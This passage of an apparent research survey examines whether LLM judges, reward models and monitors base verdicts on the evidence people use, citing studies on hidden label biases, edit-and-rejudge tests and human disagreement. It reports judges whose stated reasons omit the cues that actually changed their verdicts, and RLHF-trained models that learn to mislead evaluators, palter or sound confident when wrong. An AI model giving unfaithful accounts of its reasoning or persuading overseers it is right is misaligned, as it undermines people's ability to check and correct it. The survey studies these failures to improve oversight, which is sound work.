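The team tested a second domain, creative writing, with different annotators. Three people judged each of 350 examples, and the team kept the 207 on which they agreed. The models' ranking stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

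A second expert's score would make a score of 0.4 easier to interpret. The three annotators disagreed on 143 of the 350 creative-writing examples, and experts often marked different steps as the cause of an AI agent's failure. A second expert might therefore also miss many of the first one's points. The limit of five reasons also lowers scores. On an example with seven expert points, no judge can score above 5/7, or 0.71.

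The measure credits only reasons that people gave. A judge would have got no credit for pointing out that promising stress relief might break advertising rules if the expert had not thought of it. False reasons don't lower the score, except by using up places in the list of five. For training, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score that also penalises points the judge gets wrong.

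Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. That phrase usually refers to an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals during training while having others, and nothing in this study suggests that any judge intended to deceive. Sometimes a judge's reasons are called wrong only because the expert gave different ones.

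### Two options make guessing easy

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. It covered reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers, and general language models doing the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the one a human expert had written.

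| Judge | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters | 44.2% |

In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human expert also prefers the first, but because the second wrongly blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

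When the researchers gave models mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference from judging pairs to the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge finds the important fault in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It will guess right about 20 times, so about 20 of its 80 correct verdicts (25%) will have no sound reason behind them. A model that guesses on 40 of 100 mathematics problems, each with a thousand plausible answers, will almost never guess right.

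The scoring may explain part of the difference too. A mathematical solution can presumably be valid even if it uses a different method from the official one, whereas a critique had to resemble the expert's. This study and the one on rationale consistency both took their human reasons from HelpSteer3, so they aren't fully independent.

The researchers checked their scoring on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 45 when it compared the judge's main points with the human critique, but on only 36 when it assessed the judge's critique directly. GPT-4o mini agreed on only 13 by the direct method. A developer who asks one language model whether another's reasons are sound may therefore get a poor answer unless a person has supplied reasons to compare them with.

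### Labels that change verdicts

An experimenter can test whether a judge's explanation leaves something out by adding a cue that should not matter and seeing whether the verdict changes. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this by adding false labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. In one run, the first text was labelled as being from 2025 and the second as being from 1950. In another, the labels were swapped. Other labels described the author as a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

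The judges chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The study measures the effect of a label by how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label:

verdict shift = share choosing the first text with label A on it − share choosing it with label B on it

GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42% when it was labeled 1950. The texts were the same both times, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed with the labels.

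| Judge and texts | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points | 4 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16 points | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 16 points | 6 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 4 points | 22 points | 0% |

With 100 pairs, a shift of five points or fewer could be due to chance even if every changed verdict went the same way. The larger shifts are harder to attribute to chance. The explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

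The shift is a net figure, so it can understate how many verdicts a label changed. If 20 verdicts moved towards the newer text and 14 towards the older one, the shift would be 6 points even though 34 verdicts had changed.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from an overlapping team, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for stories. The figures in brackets are the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

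| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points (0%) | 16 points (0%) | 8 points (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points (1%) | 7 points (0%) | 19 points (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points (0%) | 45 points (1.5%) | 35 points (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points (5%) | 25 points (0%) | 74 points (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points (0%) | 25 points (0%) | 65 points (1.5%) |
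| Llama 3 70B | 14 points (0%) | 11 points (0%) | 46 points (5.5%) |

The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku, which changed at least 71 of 100 verdicts when the dates were swapped but never mentioned a date. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of 200 explanations (13%). But at least 74 of its verdicts changed with the education label, so for at least 48 of them, neither explanation in the pair mentioned education.

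On factual answers, the date shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points, Gemini's by 13 and Llama's by 37, but none of their explanations mentioned it. The date shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen3's by 32, and 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen3's mentioned it. Gemma and Qwen3 rarely mentioned dates when judging stories, so whether a judge mentions a label depends on the task as well as the model.

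GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in the two studies, so the second study probably doesn't independently confirm the result for that model. All six judges are also older than today's best models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels about a text's source still affected scores in a group of judges that included the newer Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, while the text's actual source had no significant effect.

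### What a mention proves

Preferring a newer answer is sometimes reasonable, since medical advice from 1950 may be out of date. A careful person might also reasonably trust an expert's answer more than an anonymous one. Preferring a story because of its date is harder to justify. But even where the label is relevant, an explanation that leaves it out misleads the reader about why the judge chose that answer.

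The instructions may have discouraged mentioning the label, since they asked for a brief reason why the chosen response was better. A short explanation can reasonably leave out a minor influence, but not a label that reverses the verdict.

A mention doesn't prove that a judge relied on a label, either. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations, but the net shift was only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, with no net shift. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which studies hints in language models' written reasoning, points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Counting mentions therefore can't replace changing the label and having the judge evaluate the answer again.

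People also leave influences out of their explanations. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT a legal case from an earlier experiment with professional judges and law students. The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy had swayed the professional judges, but none of the explanations from judges, students or GPT mentioned it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had people judge debates in which some arguments exploited known biases, and 245 of them explained their decisions. Those who cited physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but people were susceptible to the biases whatever reasons they gave.

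The experts behind HelpSteer3 may likewise have been swayed by things they didn't mention, such as formatting. Rationale consistency compares the reasons an overseer and a person give, which may differ from what decided their verdicts.

### Writing the evidence down first

A judge that gives its verdict first can invent reasons to fit it. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by having the judge write down the evidence before it decides. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) shows that this order doesn't guarantee that the evidence determines the verdict.

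The study used 150 factual claims that, according to the dataset, had both supporting and refuting evidence. The judges could choose the verdict "conflicting". In one condition, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides, then decided with that list available.

GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 one-sided verdicts and had listed opposing evidence for 23 of them. In these cases, the judges had typically listed two pieces of opposing evidence.

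Some of these verdicts may be defensible. For example, one claim in the study is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a reservation about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A person might reasonably call the general claim false despite the reservation. Xu didn't complete a planned human review of the labels, so the number of real errors is unknown.

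In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter procedure on five small open models. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It must then score and rank the texts from those notes alone, without changing them.

Most of the tests used two summaries with the same content, both written by the same language model. The judges first saw false labels saying which kind of software had written each summary, and then the labels changed. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76–85% of cases. Telling them to consider the four criteria, without fixed notes, made little difference (76–82%). With fixed notes, only 5–22% of verdicts changed.

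Ties may explain part of this improvement. Without labels, judges with fixed notes called 82–94% of comparisons a tie, while judges that gave a verdict directly almost never did. A tie is sensible when two summaries have the same content, but it leaves no preference for labels to reverse. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because judges told to consider the four criteria also called a tie in about 71–84% of comparisons without labels, yet most of their verdicts changed with the labels. But because the test used equivalent summaries, it is weaker evidence that fixed notes protect a judge from labels when one text is better.

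The judges also rewrote their explanations substantially when a label changed but the verdict didn't. Since the texts hadn't changed either, at least one of the two explanations was probably incomplete.

### Removing the stated reason

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to remove the part of the answer it is based on and ask the overseer for a new verdict, as in the test for decisive evidence. The same reasons can also be compared with an expert's, so this test combines the two approaches.

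Suppose three judges reject the same answer and give the same two reasons, that a figure is wrong and that the answer cites no source. An expert gave these reasons too, so all three judges have perfect rationale consistency. But they differ in which edits to the answer change their verdicts.

| Edit to the answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | Reject | Reject |
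| Figure corrected | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Source added | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Figure corrected and source added | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Unrelated sentence reworded | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Judge B rejected the answer because of the figure, and the missing source made no difference to its verdict. Either fault was enough for Judge A to reject the answer, so its verdict changed only when the experimenter fixed both. Judge C must have had another reason that it didn't state. Without the combined edit, Judge A and Judge C would look the same. The last row controls for judges that react to any edit.

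*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Each system rejected a patient and stated its grounds. A language model then edited the patient's record so that those grounds no longer applied, and the system judged the edited record. The measure is:

flip rate = verdicts that changed / valid edited records

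The best result was 65.0%, for a version of GPT-4.1 that reasoned step by step before deciding. A similar version of GPT-5 reached 59.5%. The lowest was 26.6%, for ZSPM, which also used GPT-4.1. So in many cases the systems still rejected the patient after every reason they had given was removed.

Some of the edits were faulty, but they can't explain all the unchanged verdicts. A second language model removed records it considered invalid, and a clinician who checked a sample of the remaining edits found only about 80% of them valid. Even if none of the invalid edits changed a verdict, valid edits would have changed it only about 81% of the time for the best system and 33% for ZSPM.

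Convincing reasons didn't guarantee a high flip rate. In a separate comparison of 16 cases, a clinician gave ZSPM's explanations an average of 4.69 out of 5 for covering the relevant criteria and 4.25 for being traceable to the patient's record. ZSPM used a different prompt for the flip test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that an expert can find a system's reasons thorough even when those reasons don't decide its verdict.

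The paper's own system avoids this problem by dividing the work between a language model and a logic program. The language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into formal statements, and the logic program derives both the verdict and the reasons from them. The translation can still contain errors, but a reader can check it.

### True reasons that are not the only ones

An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will still be refused because of the home.

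In the study, 20 language models explained decisions that followed written rules. Because the rules were exact, a program could calculate every ground for a refusal. Reversing a refusal requires undoing every ground that would be enough by itself. When a refusal had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that correctly gave at least one complete ground didn't mention enough for the person to get a different result.

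These models explained a rule system's decisions rather than their own verdicts, but the same caution applies to LLM judges. An answer may have a wrong figure, an insulting tone and a missing conclusion, and a judge that mentions only the figure may have relied on all three. Asking for every reason helps to separate incomplete explanations from false ones. In the study of clinical trials, one system's flip rate was 48.9% with ordinary instructions and 57.7% when the instructions asked for all the changes that would make the patient eligible. The higher rate is still far from 100%, so reasons that the system left out but could have listed on request probably explain only part of the problem.

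Some judges also fail to respond to a criterion that the experimenter gives them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small language model, Mistral 7B, wrote pairs of responses to the same conversation, one meant to meet a stated criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though a model this small may not always have met or violated the criterion as intended. Still, a judge that says it applied a criterion may not have responded to it.

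Adding a missing explanation to a chatbot's answer also makes the answer longer, so the experimenter should add an irrelevant passage of the same length to another copy as a control. A complaint about tone is harder to test, because changing the tone usually means changing words throughout the answer.

The advertising slogans would make a good first test. Three of the expert's four points count against the losing set, which breaks the limit, leaves out the product's name and uses hashtags. An experimenter could fix these faults separately and then together, while keeping the idea of playing "in advance". With all three fixed, the expert's only remaining point is that the original winner lacks this idea, so a judge that relied on the expert's points should reverse its choice. If o3 reversed and o3-mini didn't, the difference in their stated reasons would reflect a real difference in what they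 relied on. The expert should judge the edited slogans too, since a person's stated reasons may also be incomplete.

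## Is human evidence the right standard?

Comparing an overseer's reasons with an expert's makes sense only if experts largely agree on the evidence and rely on good evidence. Several studies cast doubt on both. Two human-rights lawyers marked largely different passages as supporting the outcome of the same cases, and people checking chatbot answers missed more factual errors when the answers sounded confident.

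An overseer that copied people exactly would copy their mistakes too. One that makes different mistakes can be more useful, if people can check what it finds.

### Do people agree on the evidence?

Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two specialist lawyers read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right at issue, the lawyers predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 combinations of case and right, their agreement on the highlighted words averaged 0.24 after correction for chance, and the highest was 0.56.

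The average case had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer highlighted 485 and the other 373. In a case with these numbers, agreement of 0.24 would mean they both highlighted roughly 150 of the same words, compared with 65 if each had chosen at random.

The team worked closely with both lawyers and thinks their disagreement comes mainly from missing information about the legal context, with little of it due to carelessness. For example, the right to a fair trial has several parts, and the task didn't specify which one the applicant had relied on. Better instructions might therefore raise agreement, but some disagreement would probably remain because the law often allows more than one argument for the same result.

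This makes it harder to interpret a mismatch between a model and a single expert. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a later study of the same court, used several experts and a majority vote. It reports that the passages behind a model's predictions were often only weakly relevant to the outcome. Single passages conveyed very little, although all the passages from a case could be informative together.

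Researchers sometimes remove human disagreement before they score a model. Wang and colleagues dropped the creative-writing examples on which annotators disagreed, and had a language model resolve conflicts among the reasons in the examples they kept. In their main test, GPT-5 left out remarks that contradicted one another. For example, it removed one evaluator's remark that an answer had named the right politician because the remark conflicted with another evaluator's complaint. These steps produce a consistent list to score against, but they hide how often people had no common standard.

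Agreement between people varies widely with the task. The table includes figures for the experts who looked for the decisive step in failed agent records and for two studies discussed below. The studies used different statistics, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| What people had to judge | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer matches a reference answer | 0.80 |
| Which step made an AI agent fail | 0.64 |
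| Which words support the outcome of a legal case | 0.24 |
| How complete a piece of legal reasoning is, from 1 to 5 | 0.09 |

### How high could an overseer score?

The lowest figure in the table comes from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom of expression cases, and three senior law students rated how completely it had covered each step, comparing its work with the court's own reasoning. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same assessments.

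Agreement was 0.41 among the LLM judges but only 0.09 among the students. Each judge's ratings correlated with the students' average at just 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with one another but can't replace human evaluators.

The students disagreed less than their agreement score of 0.09 suggests. They gave nearly all the steps a 4 or 5, so even unrelated ratings would often match, and 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other. The difference between the students and the models also depends on the criterion. For conciseness, agreement was 0.08 among the models and 0.11 among the students.

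The students' average is also too noisy for any judge to match closely. If agreement between single raters is α, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability = *k* × α / (1 + (*k* − 1) × α)

With three raters and an α of 0.09, the reliability of their average is 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of the reliability. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds of that, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is one-third. These estimates are rough because the study had only 22 cases and the formula assumes that the students' errors were unrelated. They still suggest that GPT-5.5 was much closer to the students than its raw correlation implies.

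A comparison with people needs a figure for how well people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) provides one for a simpler task. Three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. Their average agreement (κ) was 0.801. Of 54 LLM judges, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and four agreed slightly more.

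A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose two people each give the right verdict on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them on 90%. Agreement between people is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper limit. Han and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the higher agreement, which is that the four models oversimplify complex judgements.

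### Confident answers hide errors

People can also agree with one another because they all overlook the same fault. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them by language models, while a separate group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

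The researchers then instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who rated the answers. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors than usual in the cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer.

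Complex language had the opposite pattern. The researchers found fewer factual errors in these answers, but the crowd workers' estimates hardly changed. So the workers responded to a misleading cue and made little use of a helpful one. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their error counts were not fully independent.

Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this could also be because better answers sound more assertive. If raters do reward the tone itself, a chatbot trained on their ratings may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

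### Can training teach a model to persuade?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a stronger version of this concern. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on scores that stand in for human approval. The researchers used it to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then spent three to ten minutes judging each output from before and after training. On items that the model got wrong both times, the rate at which people accepted the wrong output rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs.

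In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to major bugs in the experiment. In the story task, the reward model scored arguments without receiving the story, and the language model usually received too little of it to find the right answer. When they supplied full stories, switched to a newer model and revised the instructions, training raised accuracy to about 70% instead of making the model more misleading. They did not repeat the tests with people or fix the programming task.

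The original researchers replied that they withheld the story deliberately, since real evaluators often have no time to check a long document. The experiment is still informative about training in which the scorer lacks the decisive evidence, but much less so about training in which the scorer has that evidence and can use it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar side effect with other tests. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

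*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) surveys human evaluations of hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models make. Researchers treat these evaluations as the gold standard, but the evaluations differ substantially in their terms, methods and even definitions of hallucination.

### When judges respond to sympathy

Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent people from using evidence they are supposed to ignore. In an experiment that *Judge AI* later repeated with GPT-4o, 31 American federal judges decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. These details had no bearing on the legal question, according to the experiment's designers.

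The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction when the precedent favoured upholding it. The judges' figures follow from the differences that *Judge AI* reports.

| Defendant | Federal judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | 40% | 100% |

Each group had only about eight judges, so the percentages are imprecise, but the effect of sympathy across the whole experiment was statistically significant. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their decision, which never happened in GPT-4o's 100 decisions.

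How sympathetic the defendant was did affect some other language models' decisions. Four newer models received all the documents in full and decided the cases at two randomness settings. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either.

The study suggests that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful because, according to the same study, those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

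Legal scholars disagree about whether ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o a better judge. Formalists want judges to apply the rules, while realists accept departures from them when applying them would be unjust or harmful. Remorse might be legally relevant if it is evidence of the defendant's original intent. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, who conducted the study, lean towards the view that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like the law students in an earlier experiment, and few people think students judge better than professionals. But this argument assumes that the professionals' decisions are the right standard.

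Decision-makers are easier to compare when the law sets a measurable goal. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges. Using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the offence.

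### Evidence people use and evidence they endorse

The federal judges never mentioned sympathy in their reasons, perhaps because they did not notice its effect or thought it improper to admit. "Human evidence" can mean what changes people's verdicts or what they would accept as a good reason after careful thought. People can be swayed by something they would not accept as a good reason, and they can accept a reason that does not change their verdict.

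| Evidence | Does it change people's verdicts? | Would they endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure they notice | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong figure they overlook | No | Yes |
| A confident tone | Often | Probably not |
| A defendant's remorse | It did in the experiment | Legal scholars disagree |

Experiments that edit an answer and record new verdicts show which evidence people use. To find out which evidence they endorse, an experimenter could give them more time and reliable sources, then show them how their verdicts had changed. Suppose a reviewer accepts a wrong answer when it sounds confident and rejects it when it sounds cautious. The experimenter could present both versions together, explain that only the tone differs, and ask which verdict the reviewer stands by.

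For most purposes, endorsed evidence is the better standard for an overseer. A company that hires reviewers to find factual errors does not want an overseer that copies the reviewers' bias toward a confident tone. But a reward model that imitates quick votes can learn that bias, which will raise its measured agreement with people.

Endorsed evidence is harder to measure, and people may still disagree about it. The two human-rights lawyers chose their passages deliberately but chose different ones. People asked to reconsider may also defend their first verdict instead of examining it, and they can't endorse sound evidence that they don't understand.

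### The case for sharing people's evidence

People can better predict and challenge an overseer's verdicts if it relies on evidence they recognise. A writer whose answer is wrongly rejected over a figure can show that the figure is correct. A score that comes from an unexplained pattern in a model's activations is much harder to dispute. In law, Raina and colleagues consider appropriate reasoning more important than predicting the right outcome, because reasoning gives courts their legitimacy.

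Relying on the same evidence as people may also make an overseer safer on unfamiliar cases. The networks for detecting COVID-19 lost much of their accuracy at new hospitals because they had relied on cues that a doctor would have ignored. This supports using evidence that is connected to the right answer, and the evidence people use often is, but not always. For example, people take a confident tone as a cue, which will fail once a model learns to sound confident when it is wrong.

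Reasoning that people rate highly doesn't always come with better verdicts. In the study by Raina and colleagues, the completeness of GPT-5.4's reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether it predicted the court's ruling correctly. The test was not very sensitive, though, because the ratings varied little and always predicting a violation would have been right in 77% of cases.

### The case for catching what people miss

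People also want overseers to find faults that they overlook themselves, and an overseer with exactly the same blind spots can't do that. Suppose a person misses a share *m*₁ of faulty answers, an overseer misses a share *m*₂, and φ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

both miss = *m*₁·*m*₂ + φ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The table applies this to 1,000 faulty answers and assumes that a fault counts as caught if either of them flags it.

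| Person misses | Overseer misses | Correlation (φ) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 120 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 60 |

The overseer in the last row misses three times as many faults as the one above it, but it is better to pair with this person because its misses are unrelated to the person's. A developer who compared the overseers only by individual accuracy would choose the wrong one.

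When a person and an overseer make different errors, they also raise more false alarms between them. If each wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, at least one of them flags 19% when their errors are unrelated, but 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. When most answers are sound, the extra alarms can take up a lot of reviewers' time.

The calculation also assumes that someone acts on every correct warning. In the first row, the overseer flags 160 of the 200 faults that the person missed. If the person has the final say and accepts only half of those warnings, 120 faults get through instead of 40. That is no better than the result when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the person accepts every warning.

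The most useful overseer for such a person would therefore find evidence that people overlook but can verify once they see it. For example, a reader might miss that an agent deleted a folder long before backing it up, but could confirm this in seconds once a monitor pointed to the line. A monitor that gave the same log a high risk score without pointing to any line would be harder to act on, even if it caught as many faults.

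In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people don't always know when to overrule the AI.

AI critics, which point out specific faults in another model's work, have had more encouraging results. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also described bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The combination may have worked because a reviewer can check a claimed bug against the code. Both studies are older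 than today's strongest models, which may find more faults but whose warnings may also be harder for people to judge.

Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so an AI isn't necessarily a good overseer for another AI. Because people make different mistakes, their judgment may remain valuable even when they are less accurate than the models.

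### Comparing people and machines fairly

People and machines can seem to rely on different evidence because of how they were tested. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should separate what a person or machine can do from how it performs under particular conditions. In earlier experiments, he and Zhenglong Zhou showed people strange pictures that neural networks confidently mislabelled. When people had to choose from the networks' labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance. A researcher who had only asked them to name each picture in their own words might have concluded that they saw nothing in it.

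Christina Funke and colleagues, who searched for a network's own minimal images instead of reusing people's, published a checklist for comparing people with networks in 2021. They advise matching the conditions as closely as possible and warn against assuming that the way people solve a task is the only way.

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) is an example of careful matching. Like Burgert and colleagues, Huber and colleagues showed each picture only briefly and gave people and networks the same 16 categories. They used everyday categories such as "dog" because people don't naturally sort dogs into the hundred or more breeds among the networks' labels.

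The 146 children, aged 4 to 15, relied heavily on shape, like adults and unlike standard networks. People therefore seem to share a standard for recognising objects from an early age, whereas the lawyers reading the same case did not share one. Some conditions still favoured people. The team chose photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, and participants answered by pointing to icons of the objects, which may have encouraged them to rely on shape.

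The conditions in the war-crimes experiment were much less equal. The federal judges had one hour and could open a trial judgment of roughly 164,000 words and a precedent of about 37,000. GPT-4o received summaries of both and had no time limit. Some of the difference in their decisions could therefore come from what each had read.

A fair comparison of an overseer with people would give both the same question, answer, supporting documents and definition of a fault. Both should be allowed to declare a tie or say they are unsure. Equal time is harder to define, because a language model can process a long log in seconds. An experimenter could test people under a short time limit and again with as much time as they want, to see which differences from the overseer disappear when people can read everything.

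The right test conditions also depend on the purpose. To learn whether a person and a monitor rely on the same evidence, an experimenter should match the information they receive as closely as possible. A company deciding whether a person or a monitor should watch its agents needs to test each under working conditions, including when the person has been reading logs for hours.

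## Can training make overseers use the evidence people use?

Developers can hold an overseer to a human standard of evidence only if they can change what it relies on. Researchers have tried altering the training data so that an unwanted cue no longer predicts the right answer, adding data about what people look at or find similar, and rewarding LLM judges for giving an expert's reasons. In image networks, adding data about people's attention or similarity judgments also changed behaviour that the training had not targeted. Rewarding LLM judges for giving an expert's reasons made them more accurate, but the published tests don't show that they base their decisions on those reasons.

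### Making a cue useless

The simplest way to discourage a shortcut is to break its link with the right answer. In ordinary photographs, wrinkled grey skin predicts the label "elephant" about as well as the animal's outline does. Training on stylised pictures, whose textures come from random paintings, breaks the link between texture and label. The network is still trained only to give the right label.

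Training on stylised pictures greatly raises a network's shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues found that it hardly changes the network's Configural Shape Score. Stylising makes texture useless, but the network still doesn't need to use the arrangement of parts because it can choose the right label from local shape, such as the curve of a tusk.

Two other methods raised shape bias without much effect on the score. One trained networks on pictures altered to fool them, and the other let only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. Part of the mismatch comes from the measure of shape bias, which compares shape with texture and so rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if the network gets no better at recognising shape.

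### Adding jargon to the worse answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a similar method on the four reward models they had compared with people. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had a given cue, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further to score the better answer above the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 examples per cue.

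Miscalibration (the share of pairs in which a reward model disagreed with most people) fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five cues. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Cue | How often reward models chose the answer with the stronger cue | Miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
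|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large to attribute to chance. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often, so lowering these rates made their choices less like people's.

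The training pairs encourage this overcorrection because the added cue always marks the worse answer, so a reward model can learn to subtract points for jargon without getting any better at judging content. The results for jargon fit this explanation, as the reward models went from choosing the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs to about 22%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Miscalibration fell by 17 points. By the earlier formula for expected disagreement, the change in how often the models chose jargon would alone lower it by 15 points, even if their choices were unrelated to which particular answers people preferred.

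A safer design would add jargon to the better answer in half of the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half, so that jargon didn't predict which answer was better. The test pairs also came from the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting as the training pairs, so they don't show how the reward models would treat jargon written by a person or another model.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, though it lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%. The reward models then chose the longer answer in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still above the human rate of 33.7%.

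### Training on maps of what people need

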